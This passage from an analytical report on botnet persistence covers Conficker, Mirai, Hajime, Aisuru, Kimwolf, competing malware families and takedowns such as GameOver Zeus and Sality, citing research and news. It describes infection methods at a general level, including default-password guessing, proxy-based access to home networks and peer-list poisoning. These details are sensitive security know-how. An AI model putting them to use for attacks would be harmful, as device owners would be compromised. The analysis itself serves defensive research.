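Some later figures suggest that the decline slowed. About seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* reported that over 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely contacting the sinkholes and that traffic was falling little, if at all. Trend Micro, a security company, detected Conficker 288,374 times in 2014 and more than 20,000 times a month in 2016 and 2017. At the median decay rate, the yearly total should have dropped by three-quarters between 2014 and 2017, but it barely fell. However, these detections come from machines with working anti-virus software, so they are a poor measure of how many unprotected machines are infected. Trend Micro had also recorded 1.8 million detections in 2013, and the drop from there to the 2014 total is far too steep to reflect cleanup alone.

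A slowing decline fits the earlier example in which some owners rarely clean their machines. A million infections in September 2014 would fall to about 3,000 by December 2026 at the median decay rate, or to about 40,000 at the rate for slow countries. These figures are extrapolations, not sinkhole counts. The higher one is more plausible, and even that could be too low if the levelling-off was real.

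### Is a botnet without an operator a threat?

Conficker does harm even without instructions from its operators. It attacks other machines automatically, and in early 2009 it disrupted military networks in Britain, France and Germany. The random domain names it generated sometimes matched those of real websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole before 13 March 2009, when millions of infected machines were due to contact it.

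Infected machines are also open to other malware, because Conficker disables updates and security software. Asghari and his colleagues compared the Conficker sinkhole data with data for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords. Over six weeks in late 2014, 284,000 of the 1.9 million GameOver Zeus IP addresses (15 per cent) also appeared in the Conficker data. Shared and reassigned addresses must account for some of these matches. Matching the addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6 per cent, which is still large for two infections that each affected a small fraction of internet users. The overlap doesn't show that Conficker let GameOver Zeus in, since a neglected computer could catch both independently.

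The most serious danger is that somebody takes control of the infected machines again. Conficker runs a downloaded program only if it carries a digital signature made with the operators' secret key, so a stranger who registers one of the domain names can count the machines but not command them. The original operators could still use the key, and some members of the Working Group thought that a capable government might find a way around the signature check.

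Such a takeover has happened with Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB sticks. French police disrupted it in August 2019, but Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that it is distributing new malware. According to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026), somebody began re-registering its old domain names about two years earlier and used them to send commands. Kaspersky blocked infections on around 15,000 systems, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. Nobody knows whether the new operator is the worm's author.

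An abandoned botnet is therefore still a threat, though a smaller one while defenders control its domain names. PlugX, another infection that persisted after its operators lost interest, poses the same problem. For Conficker A and B alone, defenders have to register or block about 180,000 names a year for as long as infected machines keep looking them up.

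## Honeypot and scanning studies of Mirai and its descendants

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Most owners of a computer with Conficker could have installed a patch, but these devices have no screen to display a warning and often no practical way to receive an update. A typical infection lasted a few hours, yet the number of infected devices stayed in the hundreds of thousands for months.

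### Factory passwords

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how the malware spread. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old remote-login service that many makers had left switched on. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. If the device accepted only one pair on the list, each round of ten guesses had about a 15 per cent chance of success. Many of the pairs were factory settings that owners had never changed, and some governments have since restricted default passwords by law.

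The infected device then sent the victim's address and the working password to a server. A separate program logged in to the victim, identified its processor and installed the matching version of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, closed the login service, killed some rival malware and began scanning while it waited for commands.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, which ran only in memory, but also reopened the login service with the same password. Most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, or roughly five attempts a second. At that rate, 250,000 devices would reach each internet address about once an hour. A restarted camera that accepted only one of the 62 username and password pairs Mirai tried would stay clean for six or seven hours on average, and one that accepted several would be reinfected sooner.

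### How researchers counted the devices

Antonakakis and colleagues combined several kinds of data from July 2016 to February 2017:

| Source | Amount of data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Network telescope of 4.7 million addresses | 116 billion Mirai scans | Number of active devices |
| Scans of the whole internet | 1.8 million replies from infected addresses | Device types |
| Honeypots and a malware archive | 1,028 program files | New passwords and exploits |
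| Domain-name lookups | 67 command-server names to start from | Separating rival botnets |
| A program posing as an infected device | 64,000 commands, or about 15,000 separate attacks | Targets |
| Logs from victims | Up to 159,000 addresses per attack | Checking who took part |

Mirai was unusually easy to recognise in telescope traffic because it put the target's address in a field of each connection request that normally holds a random number. About 86 of the 370 billion packets that the telescope received would have matched this pattern by chance.

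A device making five attempts a second reaches a telescope of this size every three minutes on average. The researchers counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes. They also ignored devices making fewer than five attempts a second. Many infected devices scanned at close to that rate, so they probably missed some of the slower ones.

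The victims' logs provided an independent check. On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit the security news site Krebs on Security with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The attack peaked at 623 gigabits a second. In a sample of the attacking addresses, 96 per cent were also scanning the telescope with Mirai's signature. A month later, an attack on the domain-name company Dyn made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. The match for that attack was 71 per cent, so other machines may have taken part.

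### Growth, peak and decline

On 1 August a single server scanned the internet for about two hours. Mirai appeared about 40 minutes later, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute and 11,000 infected within ten minutes. The preliminary scan had presumably found many of these devices. After 20 hours, Mirai had infected 64,500 devices.

Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai a doubling time of 75 minutes, slower than Code Red's 37 minutes. That is the average over the first 20 hours, as Mirai grew from one device to 64,500. It describes the outbreak poorly because growth slowed sharply after the first ten minutes. From then until the twentieth hour, the number of infected devices took nearly eight hours to double on average.

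In September 2016 the Mirai botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It jumped to 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

The November peak occurred because some versions of Mirai began on 26 November to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Networks in Ireland and Britain rose to rank among the most infected, then dropped back by 10 December. The German provider Deutsche Telekom could send a patch to its routers without involving customers. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the patch took effect only after a restart, which would also have cleared Mirai from memory.

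The router infections died out in about two weeks, while devices with open passwords kept the botnet going. This is good evidence that the ability to patch devices affects how long infections last, although the two groups also differed in country and provider.

Three networks in Latin America and Vietnam accounted for 30 per cent of the later fall to 100,000, and the largest, Telefónica Colombia, lost 98.5 per cent of its infections. Tens of thousands of households are unlikely to have changed their passwords in the same few months, so the provider probably intervened, perhaps only by filtering traffic.

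### Which devices Mirai infected

Scans of Mirai-infected addresses found many home routers as well as the cameras and video recorders described in early news reports, but the proportions depended on which service the researchers contacted. Among infected addresses that answered on the encrypted web service, 37 per cent were recognisably cameras or recorders and 6 per cent were routers. On the file-transfer service, half were routers and fewer than 1 per cent were cameras or recorders. The researchers could not identify the type of device from more than two-thirds of all replies, and Mirai shut down some of the services that would have identified it.

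Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 per cent of Mirai infections in September 2016. The United States had the largest share of Code Red, Slammer and Witty infections, so Mirai infected a different population of machines, whose locations reflected where a few manufacturers sold their products.

### After the release of the source code

On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author published its source code on a hacker forum. Antonakakis and colleagues traced shared addresses and domain names among command servers and found 33 groups with no infrastructure in common, which suggests many separate operators. Domain lookups at a large US internet provider indicate that the original botnet was the largest until early October and that two newer ones overtook it in mid-October. Control of the infected devices changed much more than their total number did.

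Mirai persisted both as a population of infected devices and as a family of variants. Arresting the first operators or seizing their servers would not have removed the code from anyone else's computer. By the time police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack in February 2017, dozens of variants existed.

Operators changed the code quickly. Between November and February, the researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords, and the program files they collected contained 371 different passwords. Variants also added exploits for software flaws, so changing a factory password no longer protected every device. Adding features did not guarantee success. The group that attacked Dyn showed no sign of developing its code and had the highest peak in lookups, while a group that kept adding passwords ranked 19th of 33.

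Mirai's descendants were apparently still important a decade later. Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets* describes all four botnets, which had infected over three million devices by March 2026, as derived from Mirai. That does not establish Mirai's share of all device malware, which depends on whether one counts program files, botnets or infected devices, since one operator can produce hundreds of slightly different files. Descent is also a matter of degree, because later programmers replace parts of the code and borrow others.

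### Hajime, a botnet without central servers

Edwards and Profetis (2016) described Hajime about two weeks after the release of Mirai's code. Hajime broke into many of the same devices as Mirai, but it used the public directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, instead of command servers. Each day an infected device computed a directory entry from a file name and the date, looked up which machines offered the file, and downloaded it from one of them. The file listed the current versions of the program and carried the operator's digital signature.

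Anyone who knew the formula could look up the same entries. For *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), Herwig, Harvey and colleagues looked them up every 16 minutes from 26 January to 31 May 2018. They then contacted the devices they found and recorded the identity key each had generated when Hajime started. Until late March, about 40,000 devices were active at any time.

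The devices making up these 40,000 changed quickly. In four months the researchers collected 10.5 million keys, or about 84,000 new ones a day. A device generates a new key when it is reinfected with Hajime and when the operator updates the main program, so one device can account for many keys. The median key lasted about five hours, so the botnet persisted even though individual devices generally did not stay infected for long.

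Restarts may not be the main reason for the short lifetimes. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If restarts were the main reason, Hajime infections would have lasted longer in the United States than in Brazil or India, but they were shorter.

Hajime's updates come close to an experiment on how a new exploit affects a botnet's size. On the afternoon of 24 March 2018 the operator added an exploit for MikroTik routers from a leaked collection of CIA hacking tools. Most infected devices checked for updates at midnight UTC. An average of 42,674 devices were active in the hour before midnight, 71,026 in the hour after, and over 93,000 a day later. MikroTik products rose from under 1 per cent to 80 per cent of the infected addresses that the researchers could check. On 8 May the operator added an exploit,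 published only ten days earlier, for another kind of router, and the total reached 95,746 within 31 hours.

Neither increase lasted. On 31 May the average was 42,042, almost exactly the level before the first exploit. The researchers did not establish whether owners had patched the new devices, rivals had taken them over or providers had blocked them. As with Mirai in November 2016, a new exploit caused a burst of infections above a much steadier level.

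The median lifetime of Hajime bots rose from 5.6 hours in mid-March to 6.9 hours in late April. Herwig and colleagues attribute this to the newly infected devices staying in the botnet longer. Another possible cause is a 26 March update that let Hajime survive restarts.

Hajime also adopted the exploit behind Mirai's November peak, about a month after Mirai did. Herwig and colleagues tracked its use through failed attacks. The exploit hid a command in the setting for a time server's name. Devices without the flaw treated the command as a real name and tried to look it up, and some of these lookups reached a central domain-name server whose traffic the researchers could sample. They recorded 125 million failed attacks this way, 97 per cent of them from Hajime.

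Hajime had not attacked anybody by the time of the study, and its operator claimed to be securing devices. But updates to the main program reached nearly every infected device within about a day, so the operator could have changed its purpose quickly. Herwig and colleagues found no way to cut it off without harming BitTorrent users or blocking innocent customers. A botnet without servers can still be shut down, however. Mozi, a similar botnet, largely disappeared in 2023 after somebody sent it a shutdown command.

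### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in late 2024. Krebs on Security reported that the botnet hit its site with a test attack of 6.3 terabits a second in May 2025, and that another attack in October reached nearly 30 terabits a second, about 48 times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on the site. The number of infected devices had grown far less, and faster home connections probably explain much of the difference. Most of the October traffic came from devices on large US networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon.

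It is less clear which botnet launched which attack. Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026) reports that observers had wrongly blamed Aisuru for several of that autumn's record attacks. The suspected source was instead Kimwolf, a variant that its operators had started using Aisuru's infected devices.

Kimwolf spread in a new way, through residential proxy services, which send their customers' internet traffic through devices in ordinary homes to hide where it comes from. Many services did not stop customers from contacting other devices in the same home, so Kimwolf's operators could reach equipment that a home router normally shields from the internet. CyberScoop reports that other attackers had been unable to use these devices. The security company Synthient counted over two million infections, two-thirds of them on Android TV boxes with no built-in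 security.

Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes one such attack. In late June 2026 the security company saw Aisuru's operators send connections through infected devices to a debugging service that Android developers use. Bitsight redirected the traffic to a honeypot, where the attackers checked whether their app was already there, then downloaded, installed and started it without a password. The app turned the device into a proxy for rent. A week later Kimwolf used the same relay server to deliver the same app.

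### Action against the two botnets

Defenders first tried to cut the connection between the devices and their operators. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf command servers, starting in October 2025. On 2 January 2026, Synthient disclosed the weakness in the proxy services. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets copied the method and began competing for the same devices.

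On 19 March US authorities seized domain names and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* attributes hundreds of thousands of attacks to the four botnets. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster 'Dort' Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he faces charges in both countries.

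Bitsight had been recording Aisuru's commands since February. In the three weeks before the seizure, it logged an average of 1,559 attack commands a day. On 19 March the number fell to zero. Bitsight began recording commands again on 15 April, using a new copy of the malware, and from then on logged an average of 521 a day. The operators tried 123 new server addresses in one week after the seizure, but later ran the botnet from about one server at a time.

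The seizure clearly disrupted the operators. The three weeks of silence are harder to interpret, because Bitsight had lost contact with the command servers and could have missed attacks. A fall in commands also does not show that any device was clean. The operators might have sent fewer commands because they had fewer devices, fewer paying customers or more reason to be careful.

By the summer Bitsight was no longer seeing new attack commands from Aisuru, but both botnets were still probing home networks. The operators of the new proxy app had evidently changed the part of the system that the authorities had seized. The app finds its servers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which a domain registrar cannot suspend.

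### Devices sold already infected

Some large botnets use household devices that carried malware before their owners first switched them on, so attackers did not have to break in. This was true of many of the cheap Android products that made up most of BadBox 2.0. Expert Insights' *Google-FBI Operation Takes Down NetNut, A 2-Million-Device Proxy Botnet* reports that Google's researchers also found components of NetNut, a commercial proxy service, inside BadBox 2.0. The FBI seized NetNut's domain names in July 2026. Two weeks earlier, according to Krebs on Security (2026), security companies had connected the service to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices.

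The manufacturer's role is clearer in a case from November 2026. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google and other investigators concluded that the Chinese company Videostrong had deliberately put malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The boxes formed a botnet called XCPE, and Videostrong sold criminals access to it.

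A botnet of boxes sold with malware already installed grows through sales. Its reproduction number can be zero because no box needs to infect another. If owners kept each box for three years on average, selling about 1,200 a day would maintain 1.3 million infections indefinitely. Closing login services or changing passwords would make no difference, and restoring the factory software could reinstall the malware. Each box stays in the botnet for the life of the product unless somebody replaces its software or cuts it off from the botnet's servers.

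One of the two routes can still lead to the other. Some of the TV boxes that Kimwolf attacked came with apps that turned them into proxies, so preinstalled software could let a later botnet in.

### Why the size estimates disagree

| Botnet | Estimate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 55.4 million | Addresses over seven months |
| Mirai | 600,000 | Devices scanning at the peak |
| Hajime | 10.5 million | Identity keys over four months |
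| Hajime | 5.4 million | Addresses over four months |
| Hajime | 40,000 to 96,000 | Devices active within 20 minutes |

The total number of IP addresses for Mirai is more than 90 times its peak number of devices, partly because addresses change. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) criticises defenders who publish such totals from months of sinkhole data. Its example is Mariposa, a botnet of desktop computers. The authorities had redirected several operators' botnets to their sinkholes and counted them together, although the largest version had only about 400,000 infections.

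Hajime's keys can be used to count infected devices even when their addresses change, but a device gets a new key each time it is infected, so it can be counted more than once. Over ten days in March 2018, Herwig and colleagues found 20 keys per address in South Korea and attributed this to many devices sharing one address. A single device reinfected several times a day would also produce dozens of keys in ten days. Counts over 20 minutes largely avoid this problem, and on 31 May they gave only 1.2 keys per address worldwide.

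Estimates for Kimwolf are harder to compare because they come with less detail about method. Synthient's figure in January 2026 was over two million. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*, which covers the criminal charges, gives more than one million. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since prosecutors may give a minimum they can prove. The Justice Department's total of three million covers four botnets that partly competed for the same devices, so it could count a TV box more than once if the box moved from one botnet to another.

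## Evidence that malware families compete for the same machines

Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid infected many of the same kinds of household devices. Competition between malware families could lower the total number of infections, or it could only change who controls the machines. The outcome depends largely on whether a machine can still be infected once the winning program is gone.

### How malware removes its rivals

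Malware code contains evidence of competition. Many programs look for known rivals on a newly infected device and stop or delete them. The programs then close the opening they came through, for example by shutting down the remote-login service. Mirai did both in 2016, but restarting the device undid both changes.

Later malware removes rivals more thoroughly. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) analyzed more than 80 samples of JackSkid. Its installation scripts removed six rivals by name, and a separate component monitored the machine for new ones and could stop them within milliseconds of launch. New versions with a different list of rivals appeared days after the seizure of JackSkid's servers in March 2026.

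Operators of cryptocurrency miners have an extra reason to remove competitors, because two miners on one device share its processor and each earns less. Many miners stop any others they find. Botnet operators also remove miners. In 2018 researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 described a version of the Fbot botnet that deleted a mining program from Android devices.

Such code shows that operators expect rivals, but not how often they encounter them. Families with different names may also belong to the same operator. Of 28 JackSkid samples from March 2026, 23 contained a secret key previously found only in Aisuru. *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), a presentation by a Nokia researcher, concludes that Kimwolf, Aisuru and JackSkid were one operation with several code bases. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast are more cautious and allow that two groups may have had the same leaked code. If Meyer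 is right, a device that moved from Aisuru to Kimwolf stayed under the control of the same operation.

### A model with two competitors

The earlier model of reinfection can include a second family. Both families can infect the same *N* machines. At a given time *I*₁ machines have the first family, *I*₂ have the second, and *S* = *N* − *I*₁ − *I*₂ are clean. Suppose that each program keeps the other out until the owner restarts or cleans the machine, which then becomes vulnerable again:

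d*I*₁/d*t* = β₁*SI*₁ − γ₁*I*₁

d*I*₂/d*t* = β₂*SI*₂ − γ₂*I*₂.

Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the reproduction numbers that the two families would have alone, in a pool of *N* machines of which *S* are clean. The first family holds steady only when *S* = *N*/*R*₁, and the second only when *S* = *N*/*R*₂. Unless the two numbers are equal, the family with the higher one keeps spreading until there are too few clean machines to sustain the other, which dies out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The surviving family, with reproduction number *R*, ends up with a share 1 − 1/*R* of the pool, the same share it would have had alone.

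If the reproduction numbers are 5 and 4, the stronger family ends up with 80 per cent of the machines. If police then shut it down completely and a few copies of the weaker family survive, the weaker family can grow to 75 per cent, so the takedown eventually lowers the share of machines infected by only 5 percentage points.

The result changes if one family can take machines from the other. Let the first family infect the second's machines as easily as clean ones, but not the reverse:

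d*I*₁/d*t* = β₁*I*₁(*S* + *I*₂) − γ₁*I*₁

d*I*₂/d*t* = β₂*SI*₂ − γ₂*I*₂ − β₁*I*₁*I*₂.

The first family now persists whenever *R*₁ is above 1. If owners remove both at the same rate, the second persists only if *R*₂ is larger than *R*₁², so it has to be much better at finding clean machines. With *R*₁ = 2 and *R*₂ = 5, the lasting infections per 100 machines are:

| Situation | First family | Second family | Total |
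|---|---|---|---|
| First family alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Second family alone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Both, no takeovers | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Both, first can take over the second's machines | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Competition does lower the total in the last case, because the aggressive family spreads more slowly. Shutting down that family would raise the total from 60 to 80.

Families can also coexist if each can infect enough machines that the other cannot, or if one machine can carry both. If a program closes the flaw permanently, it reduces *N*, which lowers the reproduction number of every family that depends on the flaw.

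### Mirai variants in early 2018

The most detailed measurements are in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022), a dissertation that includes work with Christian Doerr. Griffioen and Doerr ran 7,500 honeypots for six weeks in early 2018, alongside a network telescope, and recorded attacks with Mirai's signature from 203,920 addresses. Mirai variants send a name as part of each login attempt, which let the researchers distinguish 39 variants. A weakness in Mirai's random number generator also let them calculate when each infection had begun.

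About 28,000 devices, or roughly 14 per cent, passed from one variant to another at least once, while 175,000 had only one variant throughout. The true share may be higher, since a device that got a new address between infections would look like a different device.

Griffioen describes the contest as largely a zero-sum game, in which one botnet grows at another's expense. His main evidence is that 88.5 per cent of new infections were on previously infected devices. But in most cases the same variant came back, after an hour and a half on average, compared with 33 hours for all reinfections. Mirai's operators receive a list of the passwords that worked, so they can return to a restarted device without searching for it.

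The long average wait also suggests that many routers in the pool were uninfected at any given time. Routers stayed infected for only 12 hours on average. If both averages applied to the same routers, each was infected about a quarter of the time, and a botnet could have grown without taking routers from a rival. The averages are rough because a few very long infections and waits strongly affect them.

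With 39 variants in one pool, the simple model predicts that one should eventually drive out the rest. Six weeks may have been too short for that, but the study also found conditions that allow coexistence:

- Variants tried different passwords. Masuta added the factory password of an old video recorder and grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in Vietnam in one day. Akuma was concentrated in Japan, where its list matched a popular mobile router.
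- Some devices had two variants at once. Mirai looked for logins on two numbered channels but closed only one of them, and 8.9 per cent of infected devices had more than one variant at the same time.
- The same malware lasted longer on some devices than on others. On one provider's network, devices with Masuta restarted after 32 minutes on average, while Hajime lasted about nine times the network's average.

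For *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), Böck, Sundermann and colleagues measured Hajime and Mozi for more than eight months. They found that IoT botnets had diverged further and concluded that no single botnet could represent the others any longer.

Larger botnets took over restarted devices from other variants sooner, with a correlation of −0.50 between size and waiting time. Griffioen writes that size explains half of the difference between variants, but a correlation of −0.50 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

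He also calculated a reproduction number of 1.0033, but his inference from it that Mirai could barely sustain itself is doubtful. About 27,000 devices a day became infected and about the same number became clean, and in any steady population each infection replaces itself once on average, so the figure does not show how fast Mirai would spread in a fully vulnerable pool. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many infections there would have been without competition. It does show that the variants did not use up the vulnerable devices, because every restart made a device available again.

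### Welchia and Blaster

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster, and entered Windows computers through the same flaw. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reported that it removed Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch, which was meant to close the flaw permanently. Welchia also used an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software, so it could infect machines that were safe from Blaster. According to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, it was due to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

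Welchia installed patches, but it searched for targets so aggressively that it overwhelmed company networks. ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) quotes a Symantec manager as saying that the worm was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

According to InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, Symantec reported that Blaster infections fell by 15 to 20 per cent in 48 hours. But DShield's *Sobig-F and Nachia update*, based on measurements of scanning, put the number of machines infected with Blaster or Welchia (also called Nachia) at a steady 150,000 or so. Both reports can be right if Welchia was replacing Blaster on the same machines. However, they used different data, and most of Blaster's early decline happened before Welchia existed.

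In the short run, Welchia increased the disruption, and there is no sign that it reduced infections. It may have helped in the longer run, since the computers it patched stayed immune to Blaster after Welchia deleted itself, but nobody counted them. Blaster was still scanning a year later, so Welchia had not patched enough computers to end it.

### Netsky and Bagle

Netsky and Bagle spread by email in early 2004 and were worms only in a loose sense, because the recipient had to open an attachment. *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (DW, 2004) reports that Netsky's author, the German teenager Sven Jaschan, told police he had wanted to remove two other programs, Mydoom and Bagle. *War of the worms* (Dean, 2004) describes how Netsky removed Mydoom and another worm, Mimail, and how its sixth version also targeted Bagle.

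Rival worm writers responded with new versions. The Register (2004) reported nine versions of Bagle and three of Netsky within days of 27 February, as well as a version of Mydoom that Netsky could not disable. By 16 March, Bagle was deleting Netsky in return. *Update on the war between Bagle and Netsky worm authors* (Alexey, 2004), a note from F-Secure's laboratory, reports that a message in the latest version of Netsky indicated that somebody else had acquired its source code.

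Removing a rival did not prevent reinfection, since a person who had opened one infected attachment could open another. The contest may have increased infections, because anti-virus companies had to recognise each new version before they could block it. No count of infected computers exists to test this. Police arrested Jaschan in May 2004, and two years later one version of Netsky was still the most reported malware on the security company Sophos's chart, according to techpartner.news. Like other such rankings, the chart counted reports, not infected computers.

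### Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot

Some people have released programs onto devices without the owners' permission, saying they would protect the devices from other malware. Symantec described one such program, Wifatch, in 2015 and estimated that it was on tens of thousands of routers and other devices. Wifatch removed known malware, shut down the Telnet login service and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device. Restarting the device removed Wifatch, and the device was then vulnerable again unless the owner had followed this advice. In 2016, Mirai still found hundreds of thousands of devices with guessable passwords.

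On its roughly 40,000 devices, Hajime blocked four channels that Mirai and similar malware used to break in. But its infections typically lasted only about five hours, after which the devices were open to rivals again. There is no evidence that Hajime lowered the total number of infections, counting its own.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, overwrote devices' storage so that they stopped working, which left fewer devices for other malware to infect. The security company Radware recorded 1,895 attempts on its honeypot in four days that March, but this count does not show how many attempts succeeded elsewhere. BrickerBot's creator, who used the name Janit0r, claimed in April to have disabled more than two million devices. He claimed more than ten million when he announced his retirement in December, but nobody confirmed either number.

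BrickerBot had the best chance of shrinking the pool of vulnerable devices because a camera it disabled could not catch Mirai again, though the owner could undo the effect by buying another vulnerable one. Griffioen's study began weeks after BrickerBot's announced retirement and counted 203,920 addresses over six weeks. Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices at one time in late 2016, so its population had clearly fallen. The decline was larger than these figures suggest, because the later one is a six-week total. BrickerBot may have contributed, but providers had also filtered traffic and some owners had secured their devices, and no study separates these causes.

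### Who took over Rapper Bot's devices

According to a criminal complaint, the botnet Rapper Bot competed with another botnet, Aisuru, in the months before US agents shut Rapper Bot down on 6 August 2025. Aisuru seemed to shrink as Rapper Bot grew. Prosecutors accuse a 22-year-old Oregon man, whose home agents searched that day, of running Rapper Bot for hire. In their chats, he and his partner expected Aisuru to collapse because it had attracted attention by attacking a well-known journalist. Rapper Bot's code descends from Mirai through Fbot, and Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the botnet had about 65,000 devices just before the arrest.

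After Rapper Bot collapsed, Aisuru took over some of its devices, according to Meyer and to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet* (2025). The article puts the number of freed devices at up to 95,000 and quotes the Google engineer Damian Menscher, who described a race to capture them and said that Aisuru took more than a quarter. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told Krebs on Security that the remaining botnets had divided up the devices, and that even a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes.

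Devices probably did move from one botnet to the other, since three specialists at different companies agree that they did. However, none of the three published records that track individual devices between the botnets, and their estimates of Rapper Bot's size differ widely. Meyer's is 30,000 to 50,000 devices, while the highest is 95,000. It is also not known how many of the devices their owners secured or switched off.

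The transfer of devices after the seizure of Rapper Bot also explains little of Aisuru's strength. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, or 8 per cent of the 300,000 that Aisuru had that autumn. Aisuru had already exceeded 11 terabits a second in May 2025, before the takedown, though observers attributed a record attack of 11.5 terabits a second in September to the captured devices.

The case fits the exclusion model reasonably well, because a competitor grew when the machines became free. Unlike in the model, the total number of infected devices can still fall if the remaining botnets capture only some of the freed ones. Menscher's figure accounts for a quarter of the freed devices, and Dobbins did not say how many the other botnets captured.

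The pool of machines has grown since then. Meyer describes three new families that appeared in March 2026 alone and copied Kimwolf's way of reaching Android TV boxes. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) notes that, a day before the four-botnet seizure, Nokia had reported a new Mirai variant that removed rivals from these boxes. Nokia also found that the number of devices taking part in attacks on a typical day had risen from one million to eight million over the preceding year. The number rose despite the rivalry between operators because they were gaining access to new machines faster than they were taking them from one another.

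## What happened after botnet takedowns and remote disinfection

Seizing Rapper Bot's servers left its devices running and vulnerable to other botnets. Seizures usually have this result, but police and security companies also use "takedown" for other actions, which have different results.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting the operators | New orders from those people | Infected machines, and malware that may still spread |
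| Seizing command servers or domain names | The operator's contact with the machines | Infected machines, and an operator who can set up new servers |
| Sending a built-in shutdown command | Most of the malware's activity | The original flaw, unless the command closes it |
| Deleting malware from owners' machines under a court order | The infection itself | The flaw, any other malware, and usually a free operator |

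Because deletion leaves the flaw open, infections can grow back if any copy survives or somebody releases the malware again.

### GameOver Zeus and Sality: cutting off the operator

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and installed CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted victims' files for ransom. It usually arrived in spam, so it was a botnet but not a worm. Its machines passed instructions among themselves and, if they lost contact with one another, tried 1,000 generated domain names a week. Investigators took over the botnet on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects infection data. They altered the list of fellow bots that each infected machine kept and seized many of the generated domains, so the machines contacted a substitute server.

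The operators of GameOver Zeus quickly lost control of the botnet. Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) cites a Danish security company as saying that new CryptoLocker infections had dropped from 8,000 a day to almost zero. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all active infected computers were contacting only the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, 2014).

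Cleaning the machines took much longer. According to CRN's *DOJ*, the number infected fell by 31 per cent, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. At that pace, half the infections would be gone after about 57 days. Conficker's median half-life was 77 weeks, but it was still infecting new machines, whereas GameOver Zeus depended mainly on spam to spread. The comparison also makes the GameOver Zeus cleanup look faster than it was, because its figure covers only the first month, when the most attentive owners would have acted.

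The June count was taken a week too late to serve as a "before" figure. Researchers had earlier estimated 500,000 to one million infected computers, according to the law firm Hunton, but the two figures come from different methods, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably measure the change. Keizer, in *Feds declare big win over Cryptolocker ransomware*, reports that the gang was spreading a new version by 10 July, six weeks after the takeover, and had switched to more centralised servers.

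Defenders used a similar technique on 31 August 2026 against Sality, a Windows botnet that had been running since 2003. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), each infected machine checked every 40 minutes whether the machines on its contact list were still online. It accepted any reachable machine that answered correctly, without checking its identity, so CrowdStrike could replace the real contacts with its own sinkholes. More than 15,000 infected machines lost contact with the operator.

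The isolated computers remained infected, and Sality does not need an operator to spread. It attaches itself to program files and travels on shared folders and USB sticks. Malware that the operator had already installed also keeps running, including a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address a user copies with one of the operator's. Isolation stops the operator from sending new instructions and malware, but owners and internet providers still have to clean the computers.

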